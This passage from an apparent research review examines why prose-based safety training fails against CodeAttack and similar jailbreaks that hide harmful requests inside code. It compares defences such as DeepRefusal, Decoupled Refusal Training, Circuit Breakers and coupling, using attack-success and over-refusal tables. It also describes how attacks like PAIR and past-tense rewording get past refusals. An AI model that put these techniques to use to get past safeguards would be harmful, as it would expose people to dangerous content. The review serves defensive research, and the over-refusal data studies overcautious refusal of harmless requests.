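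Accurate probes also don't prove that a model represents harm in a general sense, because they may partly respond to alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes kept similar accuracy when related models' directions had rotated by up to 35°. But on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Vocabulary could help a probe most when the requests are openly harmful.

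CodeAttack and harmful fine-tuning therefore appear to produce similar behaviour in different ways. After harmful fine-tuning, a sign of harm remains but no longer leads to refusal, whereas with CodeAttack the usual sign is nearly absent before the model answers. The two results are hard to compare directly, because one study trained a new probe for each model and the other used fixed directions derived from ordinary prose. Training a probe on harmful and harmless programs, then testing it on programs with a different structure, would make the comparison fairer.

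### What this implies for the two hypotheses

The low projections fit the distance hypothesis, but they do not test its claim that refusals weaken gradually as prompts become less like prose. Chua and colleagues treated CodeAttack as one category, so their results do not show whether a request encoded as a readable string produces a stronger sign of harm than one encoded as a stack. Measuring each encoding separately would help test the claim, provided the model recovered the request correctly in each.

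The distance hypothesis also has to explain why the harmfulness signal disappears along with the refusal signal. Safety training may not be the only source of a model's representation of harm. An exploratory post, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, found that directions from late pretraining could already steer the finished chat model, though only modestly, and that directions from later training stages worked much better. Since pretraining includes a great deal of code, a lack of code in the safety data explains missing refusals more naturally than it explains a complete failure to represent harm.

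The completion-priority hypothesis can be read in two ways. If it means that the model detects harm and finishes the program anyway, the activations should resemble those for the persona attack in Llama, with a high projection on the harmfulness direction and a low one on the refusal direction. CodeAttack does not show this pattern before the answer begins. If it means that the task of completing code keeps the model from checking for harm at all, we would expect low projections on both directions.

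Accounts conflict on whether CodeAttack answers produce a moderate sign of harm in the model or remain grouped with harmless text. If they produce that sign, the model continues despite it, and completion may take priority once writing has begun. If they remain grouped with harmless text, the model may not detect the harm at any stage. Competition between attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, is a plausible mechanism for the first possibility. *SpecCloak* (2026) cites earlier evidence that these heads can compete, with some promoting continuation and others supporting safety. That evidence would need to be tested on unfinished programs before it could explain CodeAttack.

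The behavioural studies lack a test that keeps the encoded request the same and changes only whether the program needs completing. Measuring activations during such a test could also make it more informative. If the harmfulness projection were low for both finished and unfinished programs, that would favour distance as the explanation. If it were high for finished programs but lower for unfinished ones, that would support the idea that completion interferes with the check for harm. If it were high for both and only the refusal projection fell for unfinished programs, the model would be detecting the harm and completing the program anyway.

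## Safety training that contains no code

If models miss the harm in CodeAttack prompts, an obvious remedy is more safety training. Developers already have large collections of harmful questions in prose, and they would need no new training data if teaching models to refuse those questions also taught them to refuse harmful requests in code.

Chua and colleagues found that safety training without code may not carry over at all to requests embedded in code. They used supervised fine-tuning to make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B refuse harmful requests written in prose, then tested both models on JailbreakBench requests and scored the average harm from 0 to 1. Llama's score fell from 0.470 to 0.047 under PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request, but rose from 0.350 to 0.455 under CodeAttack, which embeds the request in code. Qwen's score under CodeAttack rose from 0.417 to 0.505.

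### Six kinds of training on two models

The same study compared refusal training with several alternatives. DPO trained the models on 3,000 pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer. Circuit Breakers changes a model's activations on harmful text so that the model can't continue the text coherently. Representation Bending rewards large changes to activations on unsafe prompts and penalizes changes on safe ones. Coupling, the researchers' own method, links the harmfulness and refusal directions.

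The table also gives over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program.

| Training | Llama: PAIR | Llama: CodeAttack | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: PAIR | Qwen: CodeAttack | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.470 | 0.350 | 10.9% | 0.748 | 0.417 | 9.1% |
| Refusal training | 0.047 | 0.455 | 23.9% | 0.157 | 0.505 | 33.9% |
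| DPO | 0.035 | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.345 | 0.397 | 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.117 | 0.277 | 11.3% | 0.515 | 0.392 | 5.7% |
| Representation Bending | 0.013 | 0.295 | 87.8% | 0.032 | 0.025 | 100% |
| Coupling | 0.060 | 0.290 | 3.5% | 0.140 | 0.340 | 2.6% |
| Coupling, then DPO | 0.000 | 0.060 | 10.0% | 0.350 | 0.190 | 5.7% |

With 100 requests per attack, some of these differences could be due to chance. The published averages don't show how widely the individual scores varied, but the variance of a score between 0 and 1 with mean m can't exceed m(1 − m). This limit gives a minimum for z if we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples. For the increase in CodeAttack's score after refusal training, z is at least 1.5 on Llama and 1.2 on Qwen, and these minimums are too low to rule out chance. For the fall in PAIR's score on Llama, z is at least 7.8. We can be confident that refusal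 training worked against PAIR and gave no comparable protection against CodeAttack, but less confident that it made CodeAttack more effective.

The gap between prose and code is clearest in Llama trained with Representation Bending. The model refused 87.8% of harmless questions in prose, but this tendency to refuse hardly extended to unfinished programs, and its CodeAttack score was still 0.295. On Qwen, the same method lowered the CodeAttack score to 0.025, but the model refused every harmless question in the test, so it was of no practical use.

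Among the single methods, only DPO on Llama made CodeAttack clearly less effective (z is at least 3.2) without making the model refuse most harmless questions, and the model still refused nearly half of them. Circuit Breakers and coupling kept over-refusal low, but their effects on CodeAttack were small enough to be due to chance.

Coupling followed by DPO did better, with a score of 0.060 and 10.0% over-refusal on Llama. On Qwen, the combination also reduced CodeAttack's score, from 0.340 after coupling alone to 0.190, but PAIR's score rose from 0.140 to 0.350. DPO had apparently undone some of the protection against PAIR that coupling provided.

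### Refusal training on four older models

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result from similar training. Their data consisted of 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 examples meant to limit over-refusal. They trained each model on the data once, then tested it on requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The table shows CodeAttack's success rate, this time as a percentage of requests.

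| Model | Before | Refusal training | With harmful prefixes | Circuit Breakers | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.1% | 58.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 42.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.5% | 77.5% | 92.5% | 15.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 89.6% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 9.8% | 0.0% |

Refusal training lowered the rate on all four models, so the increases that Chua and colleagues found do not always occur. After training, no model answered more than 0.2% of plain harmful requests, but Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma still answered between 59% and 78% of requests in CodeAttack form.

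The amount of training might explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Chua and colleagues trained on 96,000 examples, counting repeats (4,000 steps of 24 examples), while Xie and colleagues used 6,500. Longer training on prose could tie refusals more closely to features that only prose has, but neither group tested this by varying the length of training. The studies also used different models and measures of harm.

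Llama 2 7B is the exception, since refusal training almost eliminated CodeAttack's success against it. The model is unlikely to have misread the requests, because it had understood at least the 49% that it answered harmfully before training. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed little, although Xie and colleagues did not report a programming test. Llama 2 had already gone through extensive refusal training, so perhaps it needed only a little more.

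Another possibility in every study of this kind is that the model has learned to decline unfinished programs whatever they contain. XSTest can't detect this because its questions are in prose. A tester would have to put "how to bake bread" in the same program and check whether the model still returns a recipe.

Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, makes refusing harder during training. It removes the refusal direction from the model's activations at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and the model has to refuse anyway. In the earlier example with two numbers, the average soup question had the activation (5, 4) and a projection of 6.2 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing the direction means subtracting 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (1.28, −0.96), with a projection of zero. The cooking assistant would then have to decline the soup question using the information that remained.

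The training contained no CodeAttack prompts, yet the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero on three models. On Llama 3, over-refusal was 28.5%, compared with 39.5% after ordinary refusal training, so a greater tendency to refuse prose questions doesn't explain the improvement. This is the best evidence so far that safety training without code can transfer to code prompts.

DeepRefusal's defense against CodeAttack did not extend to Mistral, where the attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time. Before the DeepRefusal training, Mistral's refusals were much weaker than the other models' and it answered 36.7% of plain harmful requests, so it may have had less of a refusal mechanism to rebuild. But DeepRefusal worked well on Mistral against most of the other attacks, so that explanation is incomplete.

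### Linking harm to refusal

Chua and colleagues designed coupling for models that detect harm but don't refuse. If every sign of harm also activated refusal, an attack that suppressed only one of the two directions would fail.

The method adds a penalty to ordinary refusal training. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the harmfulness and refusal directions, which range from −1 to 1. For a harmful request, the penalty is:

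L_harmful = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

For a harmless request, it is:

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Suppose a harmful request gives p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, mostly from the weak refusal signal, p_ref. Training reduces the penalty by raising both values until each reaches 0.5. If "how to bake bread" gives p_harm = 0.1 and p_ref = −0.2, the penalty is 0.1, and training lowers only p_harm.

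The method applies the same penalty to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of an answer. A separate term keeps responses to harmless requests close to the original model's, which probably helps explain the low over-refusal.

The two values are linked only indirectly, through training that pushes both up on harmful examples and down on harmless ones. The formula itself doesn't make one depend on the other. The link should work best on inputs that resemble the training examples or already show some sign of harm.

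Chua and colleagues explain the weak result on CodeAttack by the size of the training signal. They write that the gradient, which determines how strongly each example changes the model, scales with the projection onto the two directions. CodeAttack prompts have projections near zero and would therefore provide almost no gradient. This does not match the published formula. While the penalty for a value p is active, the size of its gradient with respect to an activation h is:

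√(1 − p²) / ‖h‖

For activations of the same length, this is largest when p is zero, so a harmful request with no projection would receive the largest gradient, not the smallest. The CodeAttack test prompts were also not in the training data, so they could not have provided any gradient, whatever their projections.

A second explanation, in the paper's discussion of limitations, is more convincing. Coupling only strengthens signs of harm that the model already produces. The model learns to refuse when it detects something like the harm in its training examples, so the training has no effect on its response to a program that doesn't trigger that detection. Training on harmful requests in code would teach the missing detection more directly.

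Even so, coupling lowered CodeAttack scores more than the refusal training it includes did. Refusal training with the term that protects harmless responses, but without coupling, gave scores of 0.390 on Llama and 0.490 on Qwen. With coupling, the scores were 0.290 and 0.340.

Applying the penalty only during the answer gave the lowest score of any single position on Llama (0.220). This makes sense if signs of harm in CodeAttack appear only once the model starts writing. But on Qwen the penalty worked better on the prompt (0.270) than on the answer (0.330), so the pattern doesn't hold across models.

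The effect was larger on bigger models. CodeAttack's score fell from 0.688 to 0.242 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.632 to 0.438 on Qwen-2.5-72B. Over-refusal on XSTest was 6.5% and 3.5%, respectively. Larger models may represent harm in code more strongly, giving coupling a stronger signal to use. Measuring their projections on CodeAttack prompts could test this. PAIR's scores on the same two models fell to 0.008 and 0.047, so the gap between prose and code remained.

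### Refusing partway through an answer

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, who had earlier developed CipherChat, argued in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) that the trouble lies in where in a response models learn to refuse. They pointed out that refusals in safety data nearly always come in the first few words. They counted refusals in 800 responses from each of two Llama 3 models under six attacks. The 8B model began 478 refusals within the first five tokens and only two later. For the 70B model, the figures were 441 and two.

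The model learned to refuse at the start of its answer, but in a code-completion task that may be too early to recognize a harmful request. The model begins by writing ordinary code, and the harmful question becomes a readable sentence only after the program has put its words back together.

Decoupled Refusal Training, their remedy, teaches a model to stop at any point. Each training example contains a harmful request q, a safe answer s and a harmful answer u. The loss for one example is:

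L = −log P(s | q, first k tokens of u) − Σₜ log P("Sorry" | q, first t tokens of u)

In the first term, k is a random number. The model receives the opening of a harmful answer and learns to follow it with a complete refusal. The second term makes "Sorry" more likely as the next word at every position in the harmful answer, with t running from zero to one less than the answer's length. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model does not learn to write them.

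Suppose a cooking assistant has to decline questions about soup, and the unwanted answer is "Chop two onions and fry them". If k is 3, the first term gives the assistant "Chop two onions" and trains it to continue with a polite refusal. The second term trains it to write "Sorry" at the start, after "Chop", after "Chop two" and so on. If each word is one token, the second term trains the assistant to refuse at six positions in this answer, while the first term does so at one.

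Yuan and colleagues trained models on 3,000 harmful requests from a published safety collection and 60,000 examples of helpful answers. They then tested the models on 200 other harmful questions, using the stack version of CodeAttack, and judged the answers by hand. CodeAttack's success rate on LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse, fell from 80.5% to 5.5%. The model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 91.6 to 89.0.

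The judging rules could have favoured this method, because an answer counted as safe if it gave too little information to carry out the harmful task. A model might have given several dangerous steps before apologizing and still been counted as safe. Yuan and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a stricter rule that allowed no harmful steps, and found that the model almost always refused before giving any.

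They also trained the base version of LLaMA3-70B in four ways to find out which part of the loss mattered:

| Safety training | CodeAttack | Text-continuation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| Harmful prefixes only | 88.0% | 25.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position only | 28.0% | 5.0% |
| Both | 21.5% | 4.0% |

The text-continuation attack presents a harmful request as prose for the model to continue. Training with harmful prefixes alone greatly reduced this attack's success rate but did not reduce CodeAttack's. Practice at every position accounted for nearly all the improvement on CodeAttack. Adding the prefixes to that practice lowered CodeAttack's success rate by another 6.5 points, but with 200 questions this difference is not statistically significant (z ≈ 1.5).

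These results complicate the late-refusal explanation. With standard training, about 20% of refusals came after the start of the response, compared with 50–55% for the three versions of the new training, including the one with prefixes only. The prefix-only version still failed on CodeAttack, so being able to refuse late in prose was evidently not enough.

Other studies found mixed results for prefix training. In tests by Xie and colleagues, adding harmful prefixes to refusal training reduced CodeAttack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 58.8% to 46.7%, but raised it on Mistral from 77.5% to 92.5%, which was higher than before any added training.

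The late-refusal account also can't explain why the string encoding worked so well on weaker models. A string leaves the request readable, so GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and CodeLlama could have refused before writing anything, but they rarely did. Late reconstruction could still contribute to the stack encoding's high success rates on stronger models.

### The cost in refused harmless questions

Training a model to write "Sorry" at every position could make it refuse more often whether or not it recognizes harm, and this partly happened. The base LLaMA3-70B model's over-refusal rate on XSTest questions was 18.8% with standard training and 64.0% with Decoupled Refusal Training.

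Yuan and colleagues added 200 XSTest questions to the training data and tested the model on the rest. Over-refusal dropped to 18.0%, while the average success rate across six attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. This repair needs little extra data, but a model trained on part of XSTest may do better on the rest of it than on other kinds of harmless questions.

The average also doesn't show how well the repaired model resists CodeAttack. An average increase of 4.4 points across six attacks totals 26.4 points. If the entire increase came from CodeAttack, its success rate would have risen from 21.5% to about 48%. If the increase was spread evenly, the rate would be about 26%. The 5.5% result on the Instruct model has no accompanying over-refusal figure, so we don't know whether that model also refuses more harmless requests.

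Yuan and colleagues reported no CodeAttack results for their 7B and 8B models, which often failed to follow the instructions. In *HumorReject*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 100 harmful requests, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. The table shows attack success rates, calculated from the published shares of safe responses, and over-refusal on 250 XSTest questions.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: CodeAttack | Llama 3 8B: over-refusal | Mistral 7B: CodeAttack | Mistral 7B: over-refusal |
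|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 65% | 4.8% | 93% | 2.8% |
| Decoupled Refusal Training | 34% | 27.6% | 74% | 74.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 11% | 4.4% | 16% | 3.6% |
| HumorReject | 23% | 5.2% | 2% | 6.0% |

Decoupled Refusal Training helped much less here than on the 70B models. The Mistral version refused about three-quarters of the harmless questions and still answered about three-quarters of the harmful ones in CodeAttack form. A difference in training may partly explain this. Yuan and colleagues applied a 95% dropout rate to the word "Sorry" for the smaller models that they trained in full. This presumably removed most of the practice positions. They applied no dropout to the word for the 70B model.

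HumorReject, developed by Wu, Gao and colleagues, teaches a model to deflect harmful requests with a joke. It used only 400 training examples, half of them harmful requests from AdvBench. Half of the test requests also came from AdvBench, so familiar topics may have helped. Still, CodeAttack's success rate on Mistral fell from 93% to 2% with little over-refusal, which suggests that safety training on prose can carry over to code.

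### Why DPO helped in one study and not in the other

Yuan and colleagues also tried DPO on LLaMA3-70B, using the same safe and harmful answers. DPO reduced the success of most attacks but not of CodeAttack. They concluded that exposure to harmful answers was not enough and that the model needed explicit practice in switching to a refusal. DPO compares two complete answers and does not provide that practice directly.

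Chua and colleagues got a different result on Llama-3.1-8B, where DPO cut CodeAttack's score by more than half. The two experiments had the same name but used quite different training.

Chua and colleagues used 3,000 pairs, each contrasting a safe answer with an unsafe one. Yuan and colleagues combined their safety pairs with pairs for 60,000 harmless instructions, which taught the model to prefer better ordinary answers. If they used all 3,000 of their harmful requests, safety pairs made up only about 5% of the total. Yuan and colleagues also used a learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the model, that was 25 times smaller (0.000002 compared with 0.00005).

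These differences suggest that Chua and colleagues trained their model much more strongly to refuse. Consistent with this, DPO raised Llama's over-refusal rate from 10.9% to 48.8%. On Qwen, the same recipe raised over-refusal only to 16.5% and barely changed CodeAttack's score, from 0.417 to 0.397, so the results for DPO conflict within a single study as well as between studies.

A general tendency to refuse can't be the whole explanation, because Representation Bending made Llama refuse far more harmless questions than DPO did but had much less effect on CodeAttack. The starting models might also matter. Chua and colleagues started with models that their developers had already trained to refuse, while Yuan and colleagues first gave a base model standard safety training. A fair comparison would train one model on both sets of pairs at several learning rates and compare CodeAttack's success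 at matching levels of over-refusal.

### Circuit Breakers and reasoning models

Circuit Breakers has the best record across several studies, but its results vary widely. On Mistral 7B, Xie and colleagues found a CodeAttack success rate of 15.4% after this training, and Wu, Gao and colleagues found 16%. On Llama 3 8B, the same two groups found 45.7% and 11%. Their rates for Llama without it were also different, at 87.1% and 65%, so the prompts, requests or judges must have differed between the studies.

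The method also needs tuning for each model. When Chua and colleagues applied the published settings for Llama to Qwen, the training had little effect. They increased the number of steps and the batch size, but this only partly reduced attack success.

Circuit Breakers training has another drawback, which its low over-refusal rate doesn't reflect. Wu, Gao and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, each preceded by a harmful instruction. Llama 3 answered 54.8% correctly before the training and 25.8% after it. Mistral's score fell from 45.4% to zero. Without the harmful instruction, both models did nearly as well as they had before training. A model that produces nonsense after detecting harm may be safe, but it is less useful than one that declines the harmful request and continues to answer others.

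Xie and colleagues reported that, even without harmful context, Llama 3's score on a mathematics test fell from 75.44 to 42.84. The lower figure is doubtful. The same table gives Mistral the same scores after Circuit Breakers training, 42.84 in mathematics and 58.82 in general knowledge, so one pair is probably a copying error. Chua and colleagues found no loss in mathematics on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

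Liang and colleagues tested several kinds of training against their 2026 adaptive method. On Llama-3-8B, the method's success rate fell from 90% to 8% with Circuit Breakers and to 38% with Representation Bending. They do not say whether the method wrote new prompts for the trained models or reused prompts that had worked on the original. If it reused them, the 8% would be weak evidence of how often an attacker who could keep trying would succeed.

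They also tested DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The adaptive method succeeded 92% of the time, even though the model could use that reasoning to identify the request in a program. After training with SafeChain, which uses examples of safe reasoning, the rate was 94%.

SafePath, which intervenes at the start of the reasoning, reduced it to 42%. The same training worked far better against two automated attacks written in prose, cutting PAIR's success rate from 82% to 8% and the other's from 90% to 4%. Liang and colleagues report no over-refusal rates for any of these models, so the reductions could partly reflect the models refusing more requests of every kind, including requests for harmless programs.

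## Safety training on harmful requests embedded in code

Safety training on prose may not reliably carry over to code, so developers can add training examples that pair a harmful request embedded in code with a safe response, such as a refusal. This makes models respond more safely, sometimes much more safely, to the kinds of programs they have seen. The available studies do not establish whether models also learn to recognize harm in programs written differently.

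### Training against an adaptive method

Liang and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and used their adaptive method to write ten programs for each. They added 100 samples of harmless code to these 500 programs and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of weights W, the new matrix is:

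W′ = W + BA

B has only a few columns and A has only a few rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and B has 16 columns, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The researchers then ran the same method against 50 other AdvBench requests, with newly written programs. It produced harmful answers to 31 of them (62%), compared with 45 (90%) for the original model. The drop is too large to attribute to chance (z ≈ 3.5), although the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 44 percentage points.

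The method can make up to five attempts per request, so the success rate of a single attempt may have fallen proportionally more than the drop from 90% to 62% suggests. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, those figures would correspond to about 37% and 18% per attempt. Attempts are not independent, because the method adapts to its failures, but the calculation suggests that training may have roughly halved the success rate of a single attempt. The 62% figure is more relevant for assessing the risk from someone who keeps trying.

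The same method produced the training and test programs, so the test used a familiar kind of code. AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates, so some test requests may have closely resembled training requests. Both should have made the test easier, yet the model still answered most of the requests. Liang and colleagues did not report whether the training helped against CodeAttack or any other code prompt.

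They also did not report an over-refusal rate for the fine-tuned model. Five out of six training examples were harmful, so the model may have become more likely to refuse unfinished programs in general.

A larger or more varied training set might work better, since 500 programs built from 50 requests cover few subjects. Larger models might also learn more from each example because they interpret code better. But the amount of code in the training data is not the only factor, since Circuit Breakers reduced the attack's success rate to 8% on the same model without any code-embedded examples.

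### Eliminating a known template

Training can do much better against a fixed template. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) started with a model already trained with Circuit Breakers. CodeAttack still succeeded against it 68.5% of the time, while none of the other five published attacks tested exceeded 4%.

The researchers had GPT-4o summarize the strategies in ten jailbreak papers, including the CodeAttack paper. A second model used these strategies to write new prompts, and the researchers trained the first model to refuse the prompts that had worked. The training data also included 20,000 ordinary conversations and questions from XSTest to limit over-refusal. After one round of training, CodeAttack's success rate was 0%.

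The same round reduced the success rate of an attack that was not in the ten papers only from 100% to 96%, and a second round reduced it to 38%. A rule-based judge produced these figures. A language-model judge had classified most of the original answers as safe, so the 100% probably overstates the danger. The attack also does not embed requests in code, so this test does not measure whether the model would refuse harmful requests in an unfamiliar program.

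After two rounds, the model's score on HumanEval, a set of unfinished Python functions, rose from 28.7% to 42.7%, but its score on MBPP, another programming test, fell from 57.2% to 50.6%. A model that refused every unfinished program would have scored zero on HumanEval, so this one had learned to refuse a narrower set of requests. It could still have learned to refuse anything that looked like CodeAttack, even a harmless request for a bread recipe. The XSTest results can't rule this out, and Wang and colleagues had also used XSTest questions in training.

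### The cost of a similar repair in prose

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) studied a much simpler weakness in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* and measured both the benefit and the downside of adding the missing examples. They found that models often answered harmful questions that had been reworded to ask about the past. A harmless example of this rewording is changing "How do people bake bread?" to "How did people bake bread?". With up to 20 rewordings per request, the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0% to 74%.

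The model was fine-tuned to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 JailbreakBench requests and tested on the other 50. Each version of the training data contained the same refusals but a different number of ordinary conversations. The conversation counts in the table are approximate, calculated from the published proportions.

| Share of refusals in training data | Ordinary conversations | Success of past-tense requests | Over-refusal |
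|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

Making refusals 5% of the training data was enough to stop the attack on all 50 test requests. Raising their share further brought no measurable gain in safety but nearly tripled over-refusal. The number of refusals stayed the same, so over-refusal rose because there were fewer ordinary conversations to balance them.

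Harmful examples made up 83% of Liang and colleagues' training data, far more than the highest share in this table. We can't assume the 61% applies to their experiment, because they used a different model, a different training method and harmless code instead of conversations. But that result makes the lack of an over-refusal test a serious gap.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in the past tense is also easier than training it to refuse those embedded in code, because the past tense is one familiar change to a sentence, whereas the same question can appear in many different programs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded requests without adapting to the model's earlier answers, which should also have made their attack easier to stop. But their over-refusal test has the same limitation as XSTest. It used borderline harmless requests from JailbreakBench and did not check whether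 the model would still answer harmless questions about the past.

### Harmless programs as training data

Ordinary conversations may be the wrong data to balance safety training on code. A harmful training example also contains harmless features, and a model can learn to refuse because of them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these features refusal triggers. For example, a cooking assistant that learns to decline only questions beginning "Explain how to make soup" may start declining other questions that begin "Explain how to".

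They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 with few remaining refusals, using harmful requests together with about 22,000 general instructions. The model's refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 99.1% on harmless database tasks and from 0% to 95.8% on school mathematics. When they replaced the general instructions with 248 harmless requests, made by removing the harmful content from the harmful requests, the refusal rates were 5.4% on the database tasks and 1.0% on mathematics.

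This made the model only slightly less safe. It answered 3% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests, compared with 0% after training with the general instructions and 80% before any of this training. It was still far too cautious with the benchmark's harmless requests, refusing 56% of them, compared with 96% after training with the general instructions. All these rates come from phrase matching, which can misjudge some responses, but occasional misjudgments can't explain a change from 99.1% to 5.4%.

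If every training program with a variable, a function and an empty list ends in a refusal, a model can learn to refuse any program with that structure, whatever the variable contains. The matched harmless example is the same program with a question about how to bake bread in the variable, paired with a recipe. Liang and colleagues do not say how closely their 100 harmless samples resembled the harmful programs.

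### Safety training for code models

Work on malicious software provides the best evidence that safety training need not make a model much worse at programming. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to fine-tune nine open models on about 10,000 requests for harmful code, some direct and others with the task spread over several messages.

After safety training, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's refusal rate on new requests from malware categories covered in training rose from 60% to 88.5%. On requests from a category the researchers had left out of training, it rose from 38% to 71%. The model's average on two programming tests hardly changed, falling from 80.1 to 79.3. Across the nine models, changes in this average ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 3.3. Since a refusal counts as a failure on these tests, none of the models can have begun refusing a large share of the ordinary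 programming tasks it could previously solve.

The results bear less directly on CodeAttack, because the requests were for harmful software rather than harmful text. The category left out of training also differed from the others in subject rather than format. The results therefore show that refusals can carry over to an unfamiliar kind of malware, but not whether they carry over to an unfamiliar kind of program, as they would need to for CodeAttack.

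When a model has to answer in code, it can respond safely to a harmful request by writing harmless code. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) describes training data for a defence called CodeShield that includes such responses. The data contains 2,000 malicious requests, expanded from 744 found in an existing safety collection. Each request comes with a refusal in prose, a harmful program, and samples of harmless code unrelated to the request.

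### Finishing the program without the harmful text

A model might also complete the useful part of a program and leave out only the harmful part. Tan, Wang and Tan (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Code*, using ordinary programming tasks with an added instruction to rename a parameter using an offensive word. The ideal answer was a working function with a different name for the parameter and a warning about the word.

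Their method, dual reasoning, is a prompt and involves no training. The model first writes down whether the instructions contain anything harmful and, if so, how it will remove it. It then lists what the function must do before writing the code. The table shows results on 820 versions of HumanEval tasks. A "correct and clean" answer passes all the tests and does not contain the offensive word.

| Model | Correct and clean, before | Correct and clean, with dual reasoning | Passes tests, before | Passes tests, with dual reasoning |
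|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.6% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 64.0% | 71.8% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 2.9% | 52.6% | 30.6% | 61.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.5% | 28.5% | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.4% | 25.2% | 71.7% | 86.0% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.6% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 4.3% |

Five of the six models became both safer and better at the task. The sixth, CodeGemma, mostly wrote explanations without code, though it improved on both measures in a second set of tasks. GPT-5.4-mini already reasons before answering, but without the special prompt it usually used the offensive word.

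Part of the gain came from a worked example in the prompt, in which a model notices and rejects a harmful renaming instruction of the kind used in the test. Without the example, the share of correct and clean answers fell from 89.5% to 70.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 52.6% to 18.3% for DeepSeek-Coder. DeepSeek-Coder, the smaller model, depended heavily on having seen the form of the problem. The concern with code-embedded safety examples is that models trained on them will depend on this too.

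Tan and colleagues give the same score to a correct program that includes an offensive parameter name without a warning and to a response that includes a warning but no working code. That may be reasonable for an offensive name, which is easy to separate from the function around it, but not for CodeAttack, where the harmful text is the answer itself and the program would contain instructions for hurting someone.

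A refusal can be adapted to a code-completion task. Suppose a cooking assistant must decline questions about soup, and a user gives it a program with a missing function that should return soup instructions as a list. The assistant could write the function so that the list contains a single line saying it can't help with soup. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 2 did something similar, completing some programs with a harmless task in place of the harmful one.

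Training on such responses would also help to test completion priority, the idea that models answer harmful requests because finishing the program takes precedence over refusing. If this is correct, a safe response that finishes the program removes the conflict, and models should learn it from fewer examples than they need for an ordinary refusal. If models instead fail to notice the harm, the form of the safe response should matter much less.

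### Training on a request and its disguised version

Consistency training pairs a harmful request in plain language, which the model refuses, with a disguised version of the same request. It trains the model to respond to the disguised version as it did to the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) selected cases in which a model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used 100 HarmBench requests paired with versions rewritten by PAIR, and tested the model on 100 different requests in the same format.

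The same approach could pair a plain question with a program containing it. Harmless questions would suit this approach too, because a model that gives a recipe when asked how to bake bread should give the same recipe when the question is in a variable. This would teach the model to respond to both forms in the same way, which is closer to the goal than refusing more programs. But if all the programs followed one template, the model might learn to do this only for that template.

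Another option is latent adversarial training, in which an adversary alters the model's activations during training and the model learns to respond safely anyway. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its version of this method reduced the success of a code-based attack much more than earlier versions did on all three models tested. The paper suggests that the adversary had produced internal states like those involved in coding. Its version also had the lowest over-refusal of any training-based defence on Qwen and Llama, but not on Mistral.

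A third approach trains a model to reason about whether a request is safe. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) proposes this because refusal training often fails on unfamiliar attacks, but its method did worse than the best alternatives on some of these attacks.

### Separating templates from harm

A controlled experiment could show what a model learns from safety examples embedded in code. Researchers would train three identical copies of a model on the same harmful requests and safe responses. The requests would be in prose for one copy, in a single program template for another, and in several templates for the third. Each copy's training data would also include an equal number of harmless requests, presented in the same way as its harmful ones.

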